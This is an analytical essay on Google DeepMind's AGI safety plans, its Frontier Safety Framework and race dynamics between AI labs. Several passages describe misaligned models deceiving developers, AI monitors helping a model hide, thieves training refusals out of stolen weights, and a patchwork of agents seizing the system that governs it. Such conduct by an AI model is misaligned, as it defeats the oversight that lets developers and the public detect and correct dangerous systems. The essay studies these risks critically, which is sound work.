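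This model does well, so Google trains it to refuse harmful requests. People will find ways to trick it, and Shah and colleagues doubt that training alone can stop them. Researchers have written over 9,000 papers on a similar weakness in image classifiers without solving it. So Google also monitors how people use the model. A program that needs little computing power checks everything and passes doubtful cases to a more capable model or a person. Google could limit the full version to customers it has vetted, much as banks check who their clients are. It also has to guard the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because a thief could train the refusals away. Finally, a Google team tries to get past the safeguards. It has full knowledge of how they work, to make up for having less time than real criminals.

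A criminal whom Google turns away can use a rival's model if the rival released an equally capable one six months earlier with poor monitoring. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* makes this point. Precautions against misuse therefore help most when Google is ahead, because they give everyone else time to fix their software before a careless lab catches up. When Google is behind, they mainly prevent Google's own model from being used in the attack.

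Misalignment is harder to detect, because the code may look fine to a busy engineer. Shah and colleagues want to improve human oversight of models during training by using AI to assist the person judging the work. A second copy of the model could look for flaws in the first's work and point to the few lines that matter, and the first could reply. The judge then has to assess a short dispute instead of the whole program.

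This works only if lies are harder to sustain than to expose. Sometimes they aren't, because a dishonest AI can give a long argument with one false step that its opponent can't find. Experiments have had mixed results. In one study, debates between skilled people helped judges reach the right answer, but debates between copies of GPT-4 did not. Even with good oversight, Google would have to find the unusual situations where the model still misbehaves and train it on those too.

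In case the training fails, Google would also limit what the model can do and watch for signs of harmful behaviour. Before release it would write a safety case, an evidence-backed argument that the model is safe for a particular use. Google couldn't argue that this model is too weak to do harm, but it could argue that its monitors would catch the model in time, provided that any AI monitors didn't help the model hide. Shah told Wiblin that Google would probably rely on this kind of argument for Gemini in the medium term. A better argument would be that researchers understand how the model works well enough to know it is safe, but according to the paper they are far from that.

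A careless rival reduces the value of Google's precautions less for misalignment than for misuse. A criminal needs only one unguarded model, so a second adds little danger, but two AI systems that deceive their developers are worse than one. Google therefore has good reason to prevent misalignment even if no other developer does. It still can't protect the world from the rival's model, and the months it spends on a safety case could put it further behind.

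### Whether the plan ignores the race

Because Shah and colleagues set structural risk aside, their plan may leave the race between developers untouched. It also doesn't guarantee that Google's own AGI would be safe, since they call the paper a research agenda with many open problems. Google could follow every step and still fail to notice what the coding model had learned.

"An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" gives little space to race dynamics because it describes Google DeepMind's own approach, and the race needs "wider societal engagement". It does say that race dynamics can make one developer's restraint ineffective, because an incautious developer may carry on. It calls technical work only half of the picture and governance "equally if not more important". The researchers want broad agreement on standards to prevent a race to the bottom on safety, and hope that their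 paper is a step towards it.

This is a fairly small step, because the paper doesn't propose who would set the standards, how anyone would check them, or what Google would do if others refused. Some of its authors had worked on these questions elsewhere, including Lewis Ho and Allan Dafoe, who helped compare four possible international organisations in 2023. The paper's scope is therefore weak evidence of what the company wanted, but it does mean that Google's most detailed safety plan can go ahead without any agreement between labs.

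The plan could still affect the race. If a published method cut the safety testing of a finished model from three months to two weeks, a lab would save much less time by skipping it. Regulators could also require precautions once they know about them. Shah and colleagues add that clear demonstrations of misaligned models could give governments a shared understanding of the danger, which would help them coordinate. But faster safety work also lets every lab release models sooner, so the race might speed up even as it becomes safer.

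### Precautions that depend on rivals

Google DeepMind turned some of these ideas into company rules in its *Frontier Safety Framework*, first published in May 2024. The version of 17 April 2026 lists "critical capability levels" at which a model could pose a risk of severe harm without precautions. These levels cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and the acceleration of AI research.

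In the framework, Google says some of its precautions would protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". It recommends very strong protection against theft for a model that could fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI, and adds that this "must be taken on by the frontier AI field as a whole".

This describes the problem the same way Shah and colleagues do, but Google can also use it as a reason to do less. When deciding whether a model is safe enough to release, Google may consider how well others have protected similar models. If a rival's model is as capable as Google's coding model and has few safeguards, Google may conclude that "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". It may also accept weaker protection against theft than it recommends, as long as that protection at least matches what others give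 similar models.

There is a reasonable argument for this. Safeguards annoy honest users and slow useful work, and they achieve little if criminals can get the same help elsewhere. But if two labs both reason this way, each can point to the other's weak safeguards and decide that its own model adds little risk. Criminals then have two models to choose from, and neither lab can stop them by improving alone. As in the assurance game, both labs would be better off if they strengthened their safeguards together, but the framework includes no offer to strengthen Google's if its rivals do the same.

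The comparison with rivals also doesn't excuse weak security at a leading developer. If Google had the only model that could automate its researchers' work, no rival would have a similar model, and whether a thief could get one would depend on Google's own security.

Google doesn't list rivals' safeguards among the factors it considers when judging whether its precautions against misalignment are good enough. The omission makes sense because every misaligned model adds to the danger. The framework also requires a review before "high-risk" internal uses, such as automating AI research. This requirement was stricter than Hassabis's proposal, three months later, for a standards body that would review models only before release. But Google's requirement doesn't apply to further development, so the company could train a successor to the coding model while its staff were still debating whether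 the first one was safe to use.

Google would also be judging itself. The outside review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* found the new version better than the last, but called its governance section thin and noted that it relied on internal judgment with limited external accountability. If a model reaches a critical level and poses a serious risk that Google hasn't dealt with, the company "aims" to tell the relevant government authorities and may consider telling other organisations. A rival deciding whether to match Google's precautions would therefore have to rely mostly on Google's own account of them.

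### Commitments and a hundred constraints

Shah doesn't want companies to make the firm promises that would help such a rival. He told Wiblin that making these promises is like tying yourself to the mast when the best course keeps changing. A few years earlier, many researchers wanted to train models on more writing about AI safety so the models could help with safety research. Many now want to remove that writing from the training data, because a model might learn from it how to play a malicious AI or evade its developers' safeguards. A company that had promised to include it would be stuck with a bad policy.

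This is a good objection to promising a particular method, and it resembles Hassabis's complaint that people write charters too early. It is a much weaker objection to a promise about pace or results. Google could promise not to let a model automate its research until outside experts had accepted the safety case, and it could keep that promise however much the methods changed. Shah might like this promise, since he prefers expert oversight to commitments. Other labs would find it more useful than the framework, which Google revised three times in its first two years.

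Shah also said that Gemini is hard to change because Google has to produce one set of weights that meets perhaps a hundred requirements, from following instructions to running quickly in many languages. A change that makes the model safer may unexpectedly damage something else, so the company can make only a few safety improvements at a time. He said that Google does care about safety, but that outsiders would do better to act as if it didn't and show exactly why their idea won't cause other problems.

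This complicates the anytime approach, which depends on adding precautions quickly. According to Shah, Google can update the filters around a model fairly easily, but changing the model itself takes much longer. If a rival were three months from AGI, Google could probably block more of the dangerous requests but might not have time to retrain a deceptive coding model. Rivals have similar difficulties, so even a lab that wanted to adopt Google's published methods might need months to do it.

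Shah expects governance, which the 2025 paper leaves to others, to have the most trouble keeping up. If AI speeds up the research that makes models more capable, he thinks it can speed up safety research almost as much, because the two kinds of work are similar. Governance needs different skills, and the people who do it may not want to hand it to AI. If he is right, labs and governments would need to settle most of their agreements before the acceleration starts.

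### AGI without a single builder

The 2025 paper also assumes that dangerous abilities will appear in models built by a few big developers. The authors admit that this assumption could fail if the danger came from many components working together, each of which a criminal could easily rebuild without safeguards. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) examined that possibility eight months later. Its five authors all worked at Google DeepMind, and one, Sébastien Krier, had also worked on the earlier paper.

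They argue that AGI might first appear as a "patchwork" of AI agents, none of which is an AGI. In their example, one agent takes on a financial report, sends a second to find news and company filings, has a third extract the figures and a fourth analyse them, and then writes the summary. No single agent could have done the whole task. With enough agents, such a network might be able to do almost any mental work. Companies have a reason to build such networks, because a cheap specialist is often good enough and the best general model costs too much for most tasks.

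This would change what it means to be ahead, because the agents could come from Google, Anthropic and a hundred small firms. Perhaps no single lab would have built the AGI, and a pause at Google would remove only one supplier. People might not notice when the AGI arrived. It could also arrive suddenly, if someone invented a better way to divide tasks among existing agents. Shah and colleagues had a similar worry, that someone outside a lab could discover a technique that makes its released models much more capable without new training.

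Tomašev and colleagues would have the agents trade with one another in a controlled market, connected to the open internet only through monitored channels. Each agent would have an identity tied to a legal owner. Automatic "circuit breakers" would slow or stop trading if activity rose dangerously fast, and human overseers could investigate. They think this market might be easier to govern than a single AGI, because people can watch transactions more easily than they can interpret a model's internal reasoning.

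The market the paper describes has its own race to the bottom. Suppose a safe agent charges $1.20 for a task and a careless one charges $1.00. Customers who can't tell them apart will choose the cheaper one, and the safe agent will go out of business. The paper proposes safety certificates that customers would pay extra for. If customers learn that the careless agent causes them an average of 30 cents of damage per task, they can see that its real cost is $1.30, more than the safe agent's. If the damage falls on strangers instead, the careless agent is still cheaper for the customer, so the paper also proposes taxes on harmful side effects, legal liability, and insurance that costs more for riskier agents.

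The paper therefore deals with a structural risk of the kind Shah and colleagues set aside, though the competitors are agents rather than the labs that train them. Its remedies still require labs to cooperate. If Google's market charged for safety checks and a rival's did not, customers and agents would move to the rival's. Tomašev and colleagues want international standards so that unsafe agents have no safe haven. They also worry that a powerful company, or the patchwork AGI itself, could take control of the system that enforces the rules. A lab with a large enough lead might then not need to build AGI alone, because it could run the market where everyone else's agents had to work.

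## The argument for competing at the frontier

Google DeepMind's leaders would prefer a joint effort, but their statements over several years add up to an argument for competing hard, though they don't seem to have set it out in one place. The argument is that somebody will build AGI whatever Google does, that the companies at the front have the most say in how it happens, and that Google DeepMind is more careful than whoever would take its place, so it should stay at the front. The argument fails if any of these claims is false. It also depends on Google using any lead it gets to be careful.

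### Whether staying out would change anything

In February 2025 Hassabis, then chief executive, told Axios that "powerful agentic systems are going to be built" because they would be more useful economically and scientifically, though he worried about what they could do in the wrong hands.

Allan Dafoe explained why in an interview published the same month by 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. He cited a well-known saying that technology only opens a door and doesn't force anyone through it, and replied that "it's military economic competition that forces us through". He argued that if one group adopts a technology that gives it an advantage, the others must adopt it too or lose their resources to that group. A group can still refuse, but it will probably either give in or become less important.

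For example, Google was in no hurry to offer the public a chatbot until ChatGPT led it to rush out Bard. Its caution had delayed its own chatbot but had not stopped OpenAI from releasing one.

Dafoe's account shows that staying out alone puts an actor at a disadvantage, but not that nobody can affect when AGI arrives. He told critics of talk about inevitability that people who want to shape history need a realistic idea of where their efforts will make a difference. If competition forces everyone to take part, one good use of that effort is an agreement that changes what competitors gain by rushing. So his account supports binding rules at least as well as it supports racing.

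A lab that treats its rivals' speed as fixed ignores its own effect on them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race and may bring smaller benefits than racers think. DeepMind's own history supports the first point. Musk and Altman founded OpenAI largely because they thought Google was too far ahead.

### What a place at the front buys

In the Stanford conversation that McDowell published in June 2026, Hassabis said that regulation should probably be "informed by the leading labs because they're seeing what's actually at the coalface". This is reasonable because the people who build the strongest models are usually the first to learn what those models can do.

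Mallaby made a similar case for Hassabis at the Council on Foreign Relations. He said that Hassabis leaving to do theoretical physics at Princeton wouldn't improve matters, so staying where he could influence AI might be a legitimate choice. As an example of that influence, Mallaby said that in 2023 Hassabis suggested to Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, that he host a conference on AI safety and invite China. Sunak held it at Bletchley Park late that year. Britain, the United States and a few other countries also set up AI safety institutes, and a DeepMind scientist became the British institute's chief scientist.

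But Google was behind OpenAI when Hassabis advised Sunak. It was also behind in July 2026, when he published his plan for a standards body, and OpenAI and Anthropic began working on a version of it. These cases suggest that a company needs to be near the front to have influence but gains little more by being first. Some of the influence may have been Hassabis's own, and he would have kept it even if Gemini had done badly for a few years.

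A strong position also doesn't guarantee influence. Anthropic had some of the best models in the world when it refused the Pentagon's terms, and the government responded by calling it a supply-chain risk. Mallaby concluded that the head of an AI lab can do little to make AI safe, because two careful labs don't protect anyone from eight careless ones. He thought governments had to impose standards on every lab.

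### The February 2025 post

Hassabis has also argued, with James Manyika, that "democracies should lead in AI development", guided by values such as freedom, equality and respect for human rights. They made the argument in Google's *Responsible AI*, a post published on 4 February 2025 that announced new AI Principles for the company. They wrote that a global competition for AI leadership was under way, and that companies and governments that shared these values should work together on AI that protected people, promoted growth and supported national security.

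The same day, Google removed a section of the old principles headed "AI applications we will not pursue". According to Bloomberg Law's *Google Removes Language on Weapons From Public AI Principles* (2025), the section had ruled out technologies likely to cause overall harm, including weapons. It also covered surveillance that violated international norms. Google had adopted the section in 2018 after staff protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract. SiliconANGLE's *Google quietly changes stance on using AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) quotes part of the replacement, in which Google promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms".

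Manyika and Hassabis didn't mention the removal in their post. They gave three new principles: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. They wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology, like mobile phones or the internet, and that governments and standards organisations had since published their own guidance. Google referred journalists who asked about the missing pledge to this post, according to Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025). Two weeks later, a letter to Pichai published by Senator Markey's office (2025) said the change had raised "more questions than answers".

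Besides weighing benefits against risks, Google now considers whether work needs custom research or only widely available technology, a distinction Hassabis explained to Perrigo that April. Open models were nearly as good as the best private ones, so he saw ordinary models as a commodity and wanted Google to save its custom work for areas such as cyber defence. In February he had told Axios that Western democratic values were under threat and that Google was "duty bound" to help where it was uniquely able to. He still opposed lethal autonomous weapons, though he noted that some countries were building them.

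The commodity argument makes it easier to justify selling an ordinary model to an army, as Google did in its 2026 agreement with the Pentagon, but it also weakens the case for being ahead. If anyone can get a model nearly as good as Google's, neither refusing a customer nor having the best model achieves much. Hassabis could answer that the small remaining gap matters a great deal in cyber defence, but he would then have to accept that it matters just as much when an army uses Gemini to choose targets.

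The claim that democracies should lead is at most a reason for American companies not to fall behind Chinese ones. It gives Google no reason to race OpenAI or Anthropic, which are also American. If all three slowed down by a little less than their lead over China, a democracy would still be ahead.

It is also hard to reconcile with Hassabis's hopes for a worldwide effort. About a week after the post, he called for international rules, warning Axios that "otherwise you'll get nations competing". The two positions are compatible if democracies use their lead to bargain for rules that China also accepts, much as Amodei proposed in 2026. The post doesn't say this. It offers cooperation to countries that share Google's values, and a Chinese official could reasonably take that to mean that all other countries are competitors.

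### War and the ingredients to win

A few weeks before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Hassabis told Perrigo, "I would advocate not moving fast and breaking things." Just after ChatGPT went viral, he told Mallaby, "This is war," and said that OpenAI had parked its tanks on DeepMind's lawn. Mallaby recalled this at the Council on Foreign Relations and called Hassabis a pretty competitive guy. One angry remark proves little about his plans, but it shows how quickly a rival's success could change the way he talked about speed.

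Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, told the staff working on Gemini in a February 2025 memo that "the final race to AGI is afoot", and that Google had "all the ingredients to win this race" but would have to turbocharge its efforts. He called 60 hours a week the sweet spot of productivity, Ma (2025) reported in *Sergey Brin told Google’s AI staff that working 60 hours a week*, citing the New York Times. Brin no longer had an executive job but kept a seat on the board, according to PYMNTS's *Google Co-Founder Pushes AI Team to Work 60-Hour Weeks*.

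The Verge's *Google’s cofounder tells AI staff to stop ‘building nanny products’* reproduces Brin's whole memo. Brin thought AGI would arrive "with takeoff", when AI improves itself, so he wanted Gemini to become very good at writing Google's own code. He also complained that Google's products were "overrun with filters" and told staff to trust users. Filters often block harmless questions, and a company can fix that without helping anyone make a weapon. Still, this was the only one of the memo's nine pieces of advice that touched on safety, and Brin was asking for fewer restrictions.

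In April 2026 Brin was still urging hundreds of employees to move faster, and he used his influence to steer resources towards recursive self-improvement, according to people who spoke to Reuters for CTech's *Sergey Brin is pushing Google to go all in on Gemini*. Recursive self-improvement is the process most likely to turn a lead of a few months into a decisive one. Google declined to answer Reuters' questions about his involvement.

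Hassabis's note to staff of 5 August 2026, in which he gave up the chief executive's job, echoes Brin's memo. "We have all the ingredients to lead from here," he wrote in the message published by Pichai and Hassabis. The sentences just before that discuss Google "as a business" and its strength in everything from data centres to applications, so he probably meant a commercial lead. Earlier he wrote that it was critical to "collectively get the next steps right" for humanity, but he didn't explain how Google's leading would help with that.

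There is some evidence that Hassabis cared less about winning than Brin did. CTech cites an earlier Reuters report that he resisted some projects that could have made money for Alphabet or improved its competitive position. His allies deny that he neglected the business. A Google spokesperson said Kavukcuoglu would now have the final say over major decisions at DeepMind, and one source told Reuters that Brin backed Kavukcuoglu. If so, Hassabis's caution is now a weaker reason to trust Google with a lead.

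Staff also felt the pressure. One engineer told Nolan about working 60-hour weeks for a long time "because there is so much to do" and because people felt they had to catch up. But Micah Hill-Smith, who runs Artificial Analysis, told her that leading on models was "pretty existential" for OpenAI and Anthropic, while Google could do very well without it because it also has chips, a cloud business and popular applications. If he is right, Google could slow down with less harm to its business than either rival.

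### How much caution a lead buys

The idea that a careful company should get ahead has some mathematical support. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race to build powerful AI in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates their model. Each team has a capability, c, which is how fast it could build the AI without precautions, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins.

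The chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's level of safety, and a disaster leaves every team with a payoff of 0. Otherwise, the winner gets 1 and each of the others gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much a team minds losing. At e = 1, losing is as bad as a disaster, and at e = 0, a team doesn't care who wins.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by choosing a level below s − Δ, which makes its payoff at most about s − Δ. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The second team therefore cuts its safety and overtakes if s − Δ is greater than (1 − e)s, which means if s is greater than Δ/e. So the most safety the leader can afford is:

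s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1

| Leader's advantage (Δ) | Chance of disaster if e = 1 | Chance of disaster if e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| **0.6** | 40% | 0% |
| **0.3** | 70% | 40% |
| **0.1** | 90% | 80% |

These percentages follow from very simple assumptions and aren't forecasts. They do show that a leader far enough ahead can take every precaution and still win, but that with a close rival it would risk losing if it took most of them.

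Google was usually behind in 2026. In the model, when a trailing company narrows the gap, the leader becomes less careful, so the chance of disaster rises even if the trailing company never wins. If Google narrows the gap from 0.6 to 0.1 when e = 1, that chance rises from 40% to 90%.

How much Google could help by dropping out depends on how far the third-place lab is behind the leader. If Google is 0.1 behind and the third lab is 0.15 behind, Google's exit would raise the leader's safety only from 0.1 to 0.15. This example may be realistic, since the leading labs' AI models were very close in late 2026, and it is the best support in the model for the claim that staying out is pointless.

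A lab in second place could do more good if it minded losing less. If Google were 0.1 behind and had an enmity of 0.2, the leader could raise its safety to 0.5 before Google had any reason to overtake it, as long as no other lab was close. But the leader would have to know that Google's enmity was low, and talk of war and of winning the final race would suggest that it was high.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that teams can become more reckless when they know more about one another's capabilities, which seems to count against the inspections a joint slowdown would need. But their model covers a single race in which nobody can make a deal. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. In that model, hidden capabilities make a slower pace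 harder to sustain, because two firms trying to keep to an agreement each need to know whether the other is cheating.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a high enough risk rules out perpetual racing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. A catastrophe hurts every lab, whoever causes it, so the risk doesn't change how much better it is for a lab to win than to lose. For example, suppose winning is worth 10 to a lab, a catastrophe is worth −1,000, and AGI has a 5% chance of causing one whoever wins. The lab then expects −40 if it wins and −50 if it loses, so winning leaves it 10 better off, just as it would if AGI were perfectly safe.

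Suppose the lab thinks it is more careful than its rival, and that its rival's AGI would have an 8% chance of causing the catastrophe. Losing is then worth −80, which is 40 less than winning, so the lab has four times as much reason to race. If its rival believes the same thing about itself, both will race harder. If racing harder raises the risk to 10% for each of them, the winner gets −90, which is worse than the −80 each expected from losing. A lab's belief in its own carefulness can therefore make everyone less safe, especially if the belief is wrong.

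### Whether Google is more careful

In 2022, Hassabis told Perrigo that some people in his field were like experimentalists who "don't realize they're holding dangerous material". But in the conversation McDowell published, he said that the heads of all the leading labs worried about the dangers. If Google fell back, Anthropic and OpenAI would now be the companies most likely to lead, so the argument works only if Google is more careful than they are.

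One test is how well Google keeps its promises about disclosure. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and other companies promised to report publicly on their models' abilities and risks, and on whether outsiders had helped test them. Companies usually do this in a model card, a document published with a new model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without one. It published a short card about three weeks later and a fuller report at the end of April.

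Google's explanation was that the release was experimental and that it had tested the model for safety. That is a weak reason, because the public was already using the model and an experimental version could harm them just as easily. In August, sixty British parliamentarians signed a letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that called the delay a breach of trust. Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments, including those from Seoul, and that outside testers such as Britain's AI Security Institute had examined the model.

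The delay probably didn't hurt anyone, but it matters because the promise was easy to keep. Google had already done the tests and only needed to write them up before the launch or hold the launch for a few weeks. If competition made even that difficult, a six-month delay for safety would be much harder. But OpenAI wasn't clearly better that spring. It released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it wasn't a frontier model.

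The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the dangers of advanced AI, rated Google DeepMind slightly behind its closest rivals in the December 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, while Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers it rated all got grades in the D range. No company scored above a D on planning for the dangers of AGI itself. Google DeepMind said an earlier edition didn't account for all of the company's safety work. This is a fair complaint, because such an index depends heavily on what companies publish, and a careful company that publishes little may score badly.

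On this evidence, Google has a decent case for staying ahead of Meta and xAI but little reason to think the world would be safer if it overtook Anthropic. The difference between a C and a C+ is also too small to prove that the world would be less safe if it did.

Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026, promising outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but The Next Web reported that Google and Meta did not. Google's reasons aren't clear. The Paris Call has no deadlines or common limits on risk. Google had also accepted independent audits in the White House accord that September, so it doesn't object to all such commitments.

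Google would therefore have given up very little by signing. Its leaders often say that acting alone is useless or would require giving up too much, but its two main competitors had already agreed to the same terms. Hassabis had also wanted more cooperation of this sort. At the Paris summit in February 2025, he told Axios that the lack of it "doesn't bode well".

### What Google would do with a decisive lead

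In *Racing to the Precipice*, a leader automatically uses its advantage for safety, because it has no other use for it. A real company could use a year's lead to test its models, but it could also use it to win customers or extend that lead to two years. So the argument for staying in front depends on what Google's leaders intend to do with the advantage.

Hassabis, Legg, Pichai, Kavukcuoglu, Manyika and Brin have all talked about AGI or about being at the frontier, but none of them appears to have said publicly what Google would do if it were so far ahead that nobody could catch up. Brin's memo ends with advice on how to win, and Hassabis's August note ends with his prediction that Google will lead.

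A few of Hassabis's remarks come close to addressing what a company with a decisive lead should do. In 2022 he said that DeepMind might "potentially" pause shortly before AGI, and in January 2026 he said he thought he would support a pause if everyone else joined. The second remark doesn't cover this case, because a company with a decisive lead wouldn't need the others to join. According to McDowell, he said at Stanford that it would be wrong for only "a few companies or even a few nations" to benefit from AGI. But Google could share the benefits generously and still make every important decision about AGI by itself.

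Others in the field have been more specific. OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter that if a careful project with similar values came close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that democracies could slow down by as much as their lead over China. Outsiders can compare the companies' behaviour with these statements, even if they doubt that either thing would happen.

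There may be innocent reasons for the silence. A plan for using overwhelming power would alarm governments and competitors even if it was benevolent, and Google's lawyers would probably object to it. The leaders may also think that no company will ever have a lead big enough to give it that power. Mallaby also doubts that one will. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that even if AI learned to improve its own code, someone would still have to build the data centres and power supplies, and law firms would have to adopt the technology one by one. He expects a long race that nobody wins, which he thinks leaves more room for deals with China.

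If Mallaby is right, Google doesn't need a plan for a decisive lead, but it also loses the most urgent reason to compete for one, because coming second would do no lasting harm. If he is wrong, whoever gets the lead will have to decide very quickly what to do with it. Google could promise now that if outside evaluators ever judged it to be a year ahead, it would spend a stated part of that year on testing and let experts from rival labs take part. Google would give up nothing unless it won, and the other labs would have a reason to mind less if it did.
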